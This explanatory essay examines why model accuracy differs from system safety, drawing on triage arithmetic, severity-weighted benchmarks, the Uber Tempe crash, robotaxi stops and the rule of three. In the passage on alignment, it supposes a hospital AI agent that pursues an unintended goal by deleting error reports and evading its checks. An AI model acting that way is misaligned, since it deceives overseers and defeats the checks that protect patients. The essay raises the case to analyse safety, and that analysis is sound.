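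Weights of 1,000 and 1 are a value judgement too. Model B misses 35 fewer patients than Model A but raises 435 more false alarms, so the two models do equal harm if a false alarm is 35/435, or about 8%, as bad as a miss. If a false alarm is worse than that, the hospital should prefer Model A. A false alarm that takes ten minutes of a nurse's time is far less than 8% as bad as a missed heart attack, but one that leads to unnecessary surgery could be above 8%. The hospital does not need an exact ratio, however, because Model B is the better choice whether a miss is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

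The right weight for each error may also depend on the number of alarms. Model B flags 590 patients, of whom 95 are in danger. If the doctors have time to see only 120 of them and choose at random, they will find about 19 of the 95. With Model A, they could see all 120 flagged patients and find 60 who are in danger. The harm a model does depends on the system around it, so a fixed weight for each error works only if the hospital can handle the alarms.

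In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for British public bodies, David Leslie (2019) recommends using a metric for total cost when some errors matter more than others. For rare events, such as an uncommon disease, he suggests precision and recall. Recall is the share of patients in danger whom the tool catches, which is 60% for Model A and 95% for Model B. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 50% for A and 16% for B. These two measures require no weights, and a tool that never raises an alarm would score zero on recall. But they don't settle which model the hospital should buy, because A has higher precision and B has higher recall.

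### Rare cases, groups and changed conditions

Even among errors of one kind, an average over all test cases can hide which cases the tool gets wrong. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 patients have a rare and deadly condition. Missing all ten lowers the tool's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than the normal variation between sets of test patients. The textbook chapter *Safety* therefore recommends testing models separately on unusual cases, such as sinkholes and odd road layouts for a driverless car. These tests cover only the cases that somebody has thought to collect.

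Errors can also fall mainly on one group of people. A tool that is 99% accurate overall might be 99.5% accurate for 95% of patients and 89.5% accurate for the remaining 5%. The smaller group would suffer errors 21 times as often. If most of the test images showed white skin, Khlaaf's skin-cancer classifier could have an excellent average even if it performed poorly on darker skin. Publishing accuracy for each group would reveal the difference, but only for the groups the developer had recorded.

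A model's accuracy also depends on the cases it is tested on, so it can change even when the model does not. Suppose the hospital uses the two triage models in an emergency department, where 20% of patients are in danger, instead of the 1% in the screening programme. If each model still catches the same share of patients in danger and wrongly flags the same share of the others, Model A's accuracy drops from 99.0% to about 91.5%, while Model B's stays at 95.0%. Model B is the more accurate of the two once more than about 11% of patients are in danger.

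Models may also do worse on new kinds of input. Leslie describes "concept drift", in which the world moves away from the historical data that shaped the model, and "brittleness", a model's tendency to make serious and unexpected mistakes in situations unlike its training examples. Deliberate interference can have a much larger effect. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested image-recognition models on photographs of road signs, then made slight alterations to the images that were calculated to mislead the models. Under the stronger of their two attacks, the accuracy of the best model, EfficientNetB0, fell from 98% to 55%. Few signs on real roads will carry such alterations, so the 55% figure does not estimate accuracy in ordinary driving, but the drop shows that the 98% figure measured accuracy only on the original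 photographs.

### Guessing and inconsistency

A wrong answer usually does more harm than no answer, because a person who gets no answer can look elsewhere. Ordinary accuracy scores count the two the same. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that separates them. It measures both what a language model knows and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis, the firm that created the test, also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it does not get right.

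This rate can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, alongside a modest increase in accuracy. Suppose doctors put 1,000 questions about drug doses to two models that are both 60% accurate, so each answers 600 correctly. Of the other 400 questions, the model with a rate of 92% answers 368 wrongly, and the one with a rate of 51% answers 204 wrongly.

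A low rate of guessing is not enough either. In the rankings that Artificial Analysis published at about that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a much smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model could reach 0% by declining every question, but it would then be harmless in one sense and useless to the doctors. The scores, like accuracy, also depend on which questions are chosen. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, most models' scores dropped although the models had not changed.

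A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model will give the same answer twice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. The study then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right, four times each. For the same five models, the average was 86%.

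Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop follows from requiring a model to succeed 16 times in a row. If their errors were spread at random, the top five models would succeed on all 16 tries only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

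Two systems with the same accuracy can call for different precautions. Suppose two triage tools each score 99% when tested once on each case. One always misses the same 1% of patients, while the other misses a different 1% each time it runs. The hospital can run the second tool several times and act on any alarm, although it will also get more false alarms. Rerunning the first tool would not help the patients it always misses, but the hospital might find out who they are and send them straight to a doctor.

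The exam probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already defeated at least one model. People also made mistakes, getting 91% right on one try at the final set in its original wording. The exam also gives no weight to severity, so a miscounted mug lowers the score as much as any other error. The results are good evidence that a model can score high on one try and still answer unreliably, but they do not measure harm.

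### Studies that measured both accuracy and severity

A few researchers have scored the same AI systems on both accuracy and harm. The two measures diverge most in a test of voice agents, AI systems that answer the phone and carry out requests. For *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) wrote 183 scenarios. In nearly all of them, the caller's words stay the same while the sound of the call changes what the agent should do. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the agent should put the disconnection on hold. In another, a caller gasps between words while asking for an inhaler refill, and the agent should get medical help.

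Mangla gave each wrong response a weight: 1 for carrying out the routine request when the sound called for protection, 0.5 for failing to act or taking the wrong protective step, 0.2 for taking an unnecessary protective step, and 0.1 for asking a clarifying question or handing off to someone else. Mangla then multiplied each weight by the stakes, which ranged from 10 for a threat to life down to 1 for poor service. The resulting ranking by risk had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking by accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

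Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni was among the three safest of the 28 agents, although it chose the right action only 9% of the time. It asked a clarifying question on 73% of the calls that needed protection. This rarely counted as correct, but it added only a tenth as much to the risk score as an unsafe action. Qwen3-Omni-30B did well on ordinary calls, but it carried out the routine request on 70% of the calls that needed protection, and its risk score was twice Nemotron's. Mangla notes that measuring risk alone rewards agents for failing to act.

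Nemotron's good result depends heavily on the low penalty for asking a question, which is a tenth of an error. That seems fair if a bank customer has to repeat a request, but too low if somebody is struggling to breathe, and Mangla acknowledges this ambiguity. Changing the weights for the stakes from 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 did not change the ranking of the systems. Counting a question or hand-off as half an error changed the order in the middle of the ranking. The disputed value judgement in this study is therefore mostly about how heavily to penalise caution.

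In Mangla's results, accuracy was a better guide to risk when measured only on the calls where the sound should have changed the agent's action. The nine agents with the highest accuracy on these calls were all among the ten with the lowest risk. Nemotron was the tenth. The two measures agree partly because the same calls contribute to the risk score. Even so, a buyer who looked only at accuracy on these calls would have picked a fairly safe agent. Overall accuracy is less useful largely because it also includes routine calls, which a dangerous agent can handle too.

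Gao and colleagues found closer agreement in a study of traffic signs. They gave 10 points to a mistake that could cause a serious accident (such as reading a speed limit of 60 as 120), 1 point to one with minor effects, and none to a harmless one. They tested three models on half of a public collection of 12,630 images, then tested several ways of combining the models' outputs. The last column of the table shows the total points divided by the number of errors.

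| System | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors | Points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 1.6 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 1.6 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 1.7 |
| All three, weighted by safety score | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 1.3 |
| All three, weighted by ChatGPT | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 1.8 |

Among the single models, the most accurate, EfficientNetB0, was also the safest. The three models' errors were almost equally severe on average, so the model with the fewest errors did the least harm. EfficientNetB0 also made fewer serious errors and fewer minor errors than either of the others, so it would have ranked first no matter how many points were assigned to each level.

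The agreement did not hold for the two best combined systems. The one with weights chosen by ChatGPT made more serious errors, 13 against 11, and more minor ones. It was still slightly more accurate, because it made fewer of the errors that the researchers considered harmless. The difference in serious errors is small and could be due to chance.

Accuracy and safety diverged more under attack. With the stronger attack method at its milder setting, VGG16 was slightly more accurate than EfficientNetB0, at 57% against 55%, but made 195 serious errors against 118. On a second collection of signs, EfficientNetB0 was more accurate, at 92% against 90%, but made 40 serious errors against 26. A model that ranks higher on both measures with normal images may therefore rank higher on only one when the images are altered.

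The severity levels are open to dispute. Gao and colleagues rate it harmless to misread a stop sign as "go right", though a car that turned right without stopping could hit somebody. A total of severity points is therefore only as reliable as the judgements behind it, even though it looks as objective as an accuracy figure.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates found that a correction aimed at severe errors can also improve accuracy. They worked with a program that sorts images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. They added a second program to detect when the first had probably mistaken a benign lesion for a malignant one, or the reverse, and to change the diagnosis. Errors of this kind fell by 34%, and accuracy over the seven diagnoses rose from 79.2% to 83.5%. On images of prostate tissue, dangerous errors fell by 13%. However, they count a cancer mistaken for a harmless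 mole and a harmless mole mistaken for a cancer as equally dangerous. Their measure of safety is therefore accuracy with two categories instead of seven and, like accuracy in the triage example, it doesn't account for one error being more harmful than another.

In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) found a clearer trade-off in predicting robot failures across 2,000 simulated journeys. The study assigned a penalty of 1 to straying from the path and 5 to nearly hitting an obstacle. Training a simple model to give more weight to failures with higher penalties lowered its F1, a score that balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.853 to 0.804. It also cut the total penalty for missed failures from 1,940 to 313.

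Most of this gain came from the model raising alarms more readily, which also increased the share of normal situations with a false alarm from 14% to 33%. When Ferzana compared methods at the same false alarm rate, the best and most elaborate weighting had almost no advantage, catching 98.6% of the serious failures against 98.4%. A developer could have gotten much of the benefit by lowering the alarm threshold, as in the step from Model A to Model B.

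XGBoost, a stronger type of model, did better than either version of the simple one. Without severity weighting, it had an F1 of 0.991, and the failures it missed had a total severity of only 24. In this simulation, using a generally better model improved safety more than weighting a weak model's errors by severity. However, no robot hit anything in the main simulation, so the comparison covers only near misses.

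### When accuracy is a fair proxy

These results fit the product formula. Accuracy is a fair guide to which of two models is safer if their error rates differ by a larger factor than the average severity of their errors. AlexNet made about three times as many errors as EfficientNetB0, with nearly the same average severity, so the more accurate EfficientNetB0 was also safer. Model B made five times as many errors as Model A, but was still the safer model because its errors were on average 36 times less severe.

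A buyer who doesn't know the average severity of errors can still tell which of two models does less expected harm in two situations. If one model makes fewer errors of every kind on the same cases, it does less expected harm however the buyer weights the errors. The second situation is when one model makes far fewer errors overall. If the worst error is 10 times as bad as the mildest, a model that makes less than a tenth as many errors as the other must do less expected harm, even if all its errors are the worst kind and all the other's are the mildest. In the triage example, the worst error is 1,000 times as bad as the mildest, so a model would have to make less than a thousandth as many errors for this to be certain.

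Both conclusions assume that the test cases resemble the ones the model will be used on, and that people will respond to its errors in the same way. They also concern only which model is safer, so neither can establish that the safer model is safe enough. EfficientNetB0, the safest of the three single models, still made 17 potentially serious errors in 6,315 images. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many signs a car passes, what else in the car would catch the errors, and how much risk is allowed.

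Leslie's guide lists accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as four technical objectives that a team must pursue for its system to function safely, and recommends making accuracy "a central component" of the team's approach. The textbook chapter *Safety* classifies accuracy under reliability, on the grounds that a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but each remaining mistake can do as much damage as before. The two positions are compatible, because fewer mistakes mean fewer occasions for harm. Improving accuracy contributes most to safety when the model is poor to begin with.

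Another advantage of accuracy is that it requires no severity weights, so a developer cannot improve the figure by adjusting them. A developer who scores a model by expected harm can try several sets of weights and publish the most flattering result. Replacing accuracy with a single figure for harm would take severity into account, which accuracy is known not to do, but it would also hide the judgement involved in choosing the weights.

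Developers can avoid both problems by publishing the number of errors of each kind, separately for the groups and conditions that matter. The maker of the prescription checker could report how many dangerous doses the checker passed and how many safe ones it blocked, with separate counts for children and adults. A hospital could then decide with its patients' representatives how much weight to give each kind of error, and see whether different weights would change the result. It cannot do this with only an accuracy figure of 99%, because very different combinations of errors produce the same percentage.

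## Why reliable parts and met specifications do not make a safe system

Even a full count of a model's errors describes only the model, which is one part of the system people use. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on what the model is used for, what engineers have connected it to, and whether somebody can step in when it goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, therefore argues that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) puts her thesis first among its seven lessons for AI: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

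### Reliable but dangerous, unreliable but safe

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses facial recognition to show that reliability is not sufficient for safety. The technology has become steadily more accurate, and people with malicious intent can use an accurate system to marginalise particular individuals or groups. A regime that wants to find everyone who attended a protest does more harm with a system that recognises 99% of them than with one that recognises half, although the less accurate one may lead it to arrest more bystanders.

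This example will not persuade people who class deliberate harm as a security problem. But a reliable program can hurt people even if nobody misuses it. If one limit in its table is wrong, the dose checker will approve the same overdose every time.

A system can be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. Airlines use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong. The errors may be costly, but they seldom endanger anyone, because crews get real-time measurements during the flight and are trained for sudden changes in the weather.

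Aviation can tolerate unreliable forecasts because flight crews catch their errors. Suppose forecasts miss dangerous weather on one flight in 100, and crews fail to notice it in time on one in 1,000 of those flights. An aircraft then flies into danger once in 100,000 flights. Forecasts that missed it on only one flight in 200 would halve that risk, provided the crews stayed as alert as before. So reliability can still improve safety under Leveson's thesis. Dobbe reports her view that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents came from failed parts, but no longer is.

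### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers can often treat the failure of a mechanical part as random, and estimate from past failures how long the next part will last. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic. They result from the software's design, and recur under the same conditions until someone changes that design. We can therefore learn little about them from the kind of failure rate used for hardware.

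A program can also meet its specification and still do harm because the specification is wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used patients' healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

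Harm can also come from the way a model and its users affect each other. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Engineers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and make more arrests there, the new arrest records will show more crime in those places. Retraining the model on those records brings the bias back, and a test before release cannot detect this.

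Some accidents happen because a design leaves a task to a person who is unlikely to do it. In 2016, a driver died near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the lorry. Tesla expected the driver to watch for such hazards, but Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

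Leveson explains many accidents by a mismatch between a process and the controller's model of it, whether the controller is a person or a machine. Dobbe lists four errors that can result: taking a harmful action, failing to take a needed one, acting at the wrong time, and stopping an action too soon or too late. All four can happen even when every part works correctly.

### The Uber crash, second by second

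At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

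| Seconds before impact | What the software detected and predicted | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
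| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Too late to steer around; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds; software starts a gradual slowdown |
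| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel; impact follows at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, detecting Herzberg from about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the impact and reported no fault during the trip. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which was a failure of accuracy. Herzberg was on foot, although Kroll and colleagues write that the software failed to recognise a bicyclist. Its label for her was "bicycle" when it identified the danger, and by then even that wrong label was good enough to predict a collision.

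How the rest of the design used this information mattered as much as the labels. Each time the label changed, the software erased the record of where Herzberg had been, so a woman walking steadily across the road appeared in the data as a series of new objects that were either standing still or following the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to consider that a pedestrian might be jaywalking. It could have predicted her path only if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label.

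With 1.2 seconds left, the software began its one-second delay. Uber had included the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The company expected the operator to take over during the delay, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if braking at up to 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

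Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Stopping within a distance *d* from a speed *v* takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which is about 0.85 g here. That was more than Uber's limit but less than the 0.92 g that police calculated the car could reach on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph.

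The Volvo also had its manufacturer's emergency braking, which Uber's engineers had set to switch off whenever their software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Each system worked on its own, but they were incompatible, and Uber solved the problem by disabling a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

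The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) therefore misstates the finding when it says the board declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, though it is right that the crash exposed missing safeguards as well as faulty engineering. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

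People are poor at monitoring automation, and research the NTSB cites found that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. A more reliable component can therefore make a system less safe. In the hospital with a pharmacist, the dose checker passed five dangerous doses a year and the pharmacist caught four of them. Suppose a better version passes only three, but the pharmacist has come to trust it and catches only one. The number of patients who get an overdose then rises from one a year to two.

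Better perception might have saved Herzberg too. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. But Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash, and they had changed much more than pedestrian recognition. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and could brake to make a crash less severe. Uber also phased out the one-second delay, put a second operator back in the car, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It could have made most of these changes without making the labels more reliable.

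### Cautious robotaxis and blocked fire crews

The Uber car failed to brake when it should have, but a driverless car can also do harm by stopping. A 2018 Arizona executive order defined the condition a driverless car should reach after a failure as a "reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop", but whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is and who is trying to get past.

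Robotaxis in San Francisco held up fire crews by stopping as a precaution, since a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. The fire department's 74 incident reports cover more than these stops, including at least one collision with a fire truck. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. Even if the cars behaved no worse there than elsewhere, any delays would have affected people who were especially likely to need help.

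Stopping is more dangerous when many cars do it at once. In one case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and robotaxis that lost their connection stopped on a street away from the event. Each car may have followed its instructions correctly, but together they blocked the road. An earthquake could cut communications across a whole city, and the stopped cars could block fire crews when they were needed most.

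Pulling over after a crash is another cautious rule that can go wrong. A robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software lost track of the pedestrian. It then pulled over, dragging the person underneath.

Stopping may still be the better choice on average. To find out, a regulator would need to know how long the stops delayed fire crews, how urgent the calls were, and how many crashes the stops prevented. The regulator can't learn any of this from a count of incidents. A developer who counts only the car's own collisions learns even less, and would record every one of these stops as a success.

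Koopman and Widen doubt that a car developer can analyse every hazard in a city's traffic, so they suggest adding rules for the car's behaviour. One rule could require a robotaxi to leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren and lights on is nearby, even if the car's software calculates no risk of collision. Another could require it to avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

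### System requirements and safety requirements

Khlaaf's distinction between system requirements and safety requirements explains why these cars could follow their instructions and still be dangerous. A system requirement states what the system must do to serve its purpose, while a safety requirement limits the harm it may cause in the process. Engineers derive safety requirements by asking what could go wrong, including when the system works as they intended.

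Her example is a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car must move into the correct lane, which it could satisfy by cutting in front of somebody. The matching safety requirement therefore forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

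This number makes the requirement testable. Suppose the self-driving car is doing 30 mph and wants to move in front of a car doing 45 mph. To slow by 15 mph at 2 metres per second squared without closing the gap, the car behind needs a gap of about 37 feet, even if its driver reacts instantly. If the gap is any smaller, the self-driving car has to stay in its lane and miss the turn, which breaks the system requirement to meet the safety requirement.

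The San Francisco cases fit the same pattern. "Stop if the software cannot determine how to proceed" is a system requirement, but someone still had to consider how a stopped car might affect others and add a rule about fire trucks.

### Is alignment a kind of safety?

Khlaaf applies the distinction to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. In engineering terms, what people want from a system is a requirement, so an aligned system meets a particular kind of requirement and may still do harm. She argues that treating alignment as safety lets developers avoid assessing risk, and that alignment should not even count as a branch of safety. The paper dates from 2023 but was not posted to a preprint server until June 2026, and its examples are image generators and chatbots such as GPT-3 and Bard.

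The facial recognition example supports her main point if alignment means doing what the user wants, because a system that helps a regime find protesters does what the regime wants. That system would not count as aligned if alignment were defined by the values of everyone affected. But even a system that is aligned in this broader sense can cause accidents. A robotaxi that stops to protect pedestrians serves a value that nearly everyone shares, and it may still block an ambulance.

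Khlaaf's claim that alignment falls outside safety is harder to defend for AI systems that act with little supervision. A dose checker has no goals that could differ from those of its designers. But suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order drugs, edit records and send messages. In training, the agent might have acquired a goal nobody intended, such as keeping the number of recorded errors low, and it might pursue that goal by deleting reports. An unintended goal like this meets her own definition of a hazard, so work that makes it less likely is safety work.

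Unintended goals would also undermine the argument from weather forecasting. Flight crews can make up for bad forecasts because a forecast doesn't act to evade them. An agent that acts to avoid its checks could make them fail exactly when the hospital needs them. A designer could not then estimate the risk as in the aviation example, by multiplying the agent's error rate by the checker's.

Khlaaf's account partly accommodates this reply, because she treats harm from failed attempts to meet an intention as a safety issue. Researchers on the other side also consider harm. Dario Amodei and colleagues, in a 2016 definition that Raji and Dobbe quote, describe an accident as a case in which a system built for a designer's objective "produced harmful and unexpected results". This definition covers unintended goals but not harm that the designer intended or foresaw. Alignment can remove one hazard,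 and it matters more the more a system can do unsupervised. A developer who had removed that hazard would still have to deal with harmful intentions, mistaken requirements and bad interactions.

### Performance taken for safety

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers routinely treat performance as if it were safety. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. The AUC in their title, short for "area under the curve", is a score for how well a model ranks cases, such as how well it ranks patients who are in danger above those who are not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

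A model's AUC is the same wherever a hospital sets the alarm threshold. The two triage models could be the same program with two thresholds, and they would then have the same AUC even though one did seven times as much expected harm as the other.

Kroll and colleagues make the same criticism of tests for bias, robustness and alignment, and of benchmarks with "safety" in their names. These tests measure properties of a model. Good results are necessary for responsible design, but they do not show what will happen once the model is in use. Adding a filter to block harmful outputs does not solve the problem, because the filter is another component. Building everything into one large model does not solve it either, and only makes the interactions harder to examine. Kroll and colleagues also trace disasters to organisations that reward speed and discourage people from reporting bad news.

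Better performance can increase harm, as when more accurate recognition makes surveillance more effective. Kroll and colleagues accept that it can also reduce harm, since a language model that gets more facts right will mislead fewer people. They still conclude that a system that causes harm is unsafe "at any AUC".

That slogan depends on an unusual definition of safety. Kroll and colleagues define it as avoiding specified losses altogether, and treat decisions about tolerable risk as a separate activity, risk management. They fear that companies under financial pressure will use talk of trade-offs to justify more harm. The fear is reasonable, but by their definition every hospital is unsafe, and halving the number of overdoses brings a program no closer to being safe. Under the standards' definition, safety depends on the amount of harm, which performance helps to determine. The narrower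 claim that testing a component cannot establish the safety of a system is sound under both definitions.

### What a developer can measure

A developer could object that the system-level view leaves little to measure, whereas an accuracy test is easy to run and repeat, and its results make it easy to compare two models. Kroll and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that technical fixes remain popular partly because they are easier to evaluate with numbers, and ask how safety processes for whole AI systems could get a similar empirical basis.

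The Uber investigation shows how much a company can measure. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. Uber could have learned from its own recordings how often its operators did this. It had chosen the one-second delay and the 0.71 g braking limit itself, so its engineers could have simulated what would happen when a pedestrian stepped out and the operator did not react. A robotaxi company can stage an encounter with a fire truck and time how long its car takes to clear the lane. A hospital can add dangerous test prescriptions to the queue and count how many both the program and the pharmacist miss.

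STAMP, Leveson's method for analysing accidents, helps engineers decide what to measure. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For each controller, they ask whether it has the right goal, can act, can observe what is happening, and has an accurate model of the process. Uber's operator could steer and brake and had a clear view of the road. But she got no signal that the software was holding back the brakes, and the company seldom checked whether she was watching. An engineer who found those gaps could have measured the time between detecting a hazard and the first alert, which in Tempe was a full second.

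STAMP does not estimate how often an accident will happen. Leveson developed it partly because she thinks such probabilities cannot be known for complex systems. A STAMP analysis can show that an overdose could get past both the program and the pharmacist, but not whether a patient's yearly risk of dying is below 1 in 200,000. A hospital that has set such a limit still needs at least a rough estimate of that risk. Kroll and colleagues also warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a STAMP analysis.

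Downtime is a property of a whole system, and large internet companies already manage it with numbers. In a practice called site reliability engineering, managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and may delay new features once a service has used up this "error budget". Outages are frequent and easy to count, but deaths and injuries from an AI system are likely to be rarer and harder to attribute, so managers using a similar budget for harm would often have to rely on near misses or staged tests.

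The objection is strongest when a developer sells a model without knowing where customers will use it, which is one reason Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. The developer cannot test how well a particular hospital's pharmacist catches errors, but it can measure the model, publish the test conditions, and list the safeguards its results depend on. The hospital has to measure the rest, and measure it again if it changes the staffing or the software.

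## How much a failure-free record can prove

Suppose the hospital that set a limit of 1 in 200,000 on a patient's yearly risk of dying from an overdose has used the dose checker for a year. It treated 10,000 patients in that time, and none died from an overdose. Its managers might offer that record as proof that the program meets the limit. How much the record proves depends on how dangerous the program could be without causing a death among 10,000 patients.

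### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one use of a system ends in failure, and suppose one use has no effect on the next. The chance of no failure in a single use is 1 − p, so the chance of no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the system has a 90% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000.

To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, an engineer needs so many clean uses that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

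(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so the number of clean uses needed is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after n clean uses, an engineer can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A hospital that treats 10,000 patients in a year without a death can rule out only risks above about 1 in 3,300. To rule out risks above 1 in 200,000, it would need to treat 600,000 patients without a death, which would take 60 years. Sixty similar hospitals could do this together in one year. By the same rule, the Space Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger disaster could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8.

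A dangerous system can easily have a clean record if the harm is rare. In the hospital with no pharmacist to back up the program, five patients a year got an overdose and one overdose in 50 was fatal, so a patient died about once in ten years, which is twice the limit. The hospital would have a 90% chance of getting through any one year without a death, and a 37% chance of getting through ten.

A hospital would learn much faster by counting overdoses than by counting deaths. A hospital that averages five overdoses a year has less than a 1% chance of a year with none, so one such year would be good evidence that its true rate is below five. To draw a conclusion about deaths from that, however, the hospital has to assume that one overdose in 50 is still fatal.

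### What "95% confidence" means

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The chance that the rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common bad systems were to begin with.

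Suppose that 900 of 1,000 dose checkers have a failure rate right at the limit and the other 100 are almost perfect. Each is tested for long enough that a run without failures would rule out the limit with 95% confidence. About 45 of the 900 bad programs will pass by luck, along with practically all of the 100 good ones. Nearly a third of the programs with clean records are therefore bad, even though each passed at 95% confidence.

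Luck matters even more when a buyer sees only the successful tests. If 20 companies test programs that are all at the limit, on average one will finish with a clean record, and that company is the most likely to advertise its results.

The 3/n figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so the true rate could be far lower, or zero. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed and recorded any failure, that future use will resemble past use (which may not hold if the software or its surroundings change), and that each use is an independent trial. If a language model answers the same question correctly 3,000 times, those answers don't count as 3,000 independent tests.

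### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

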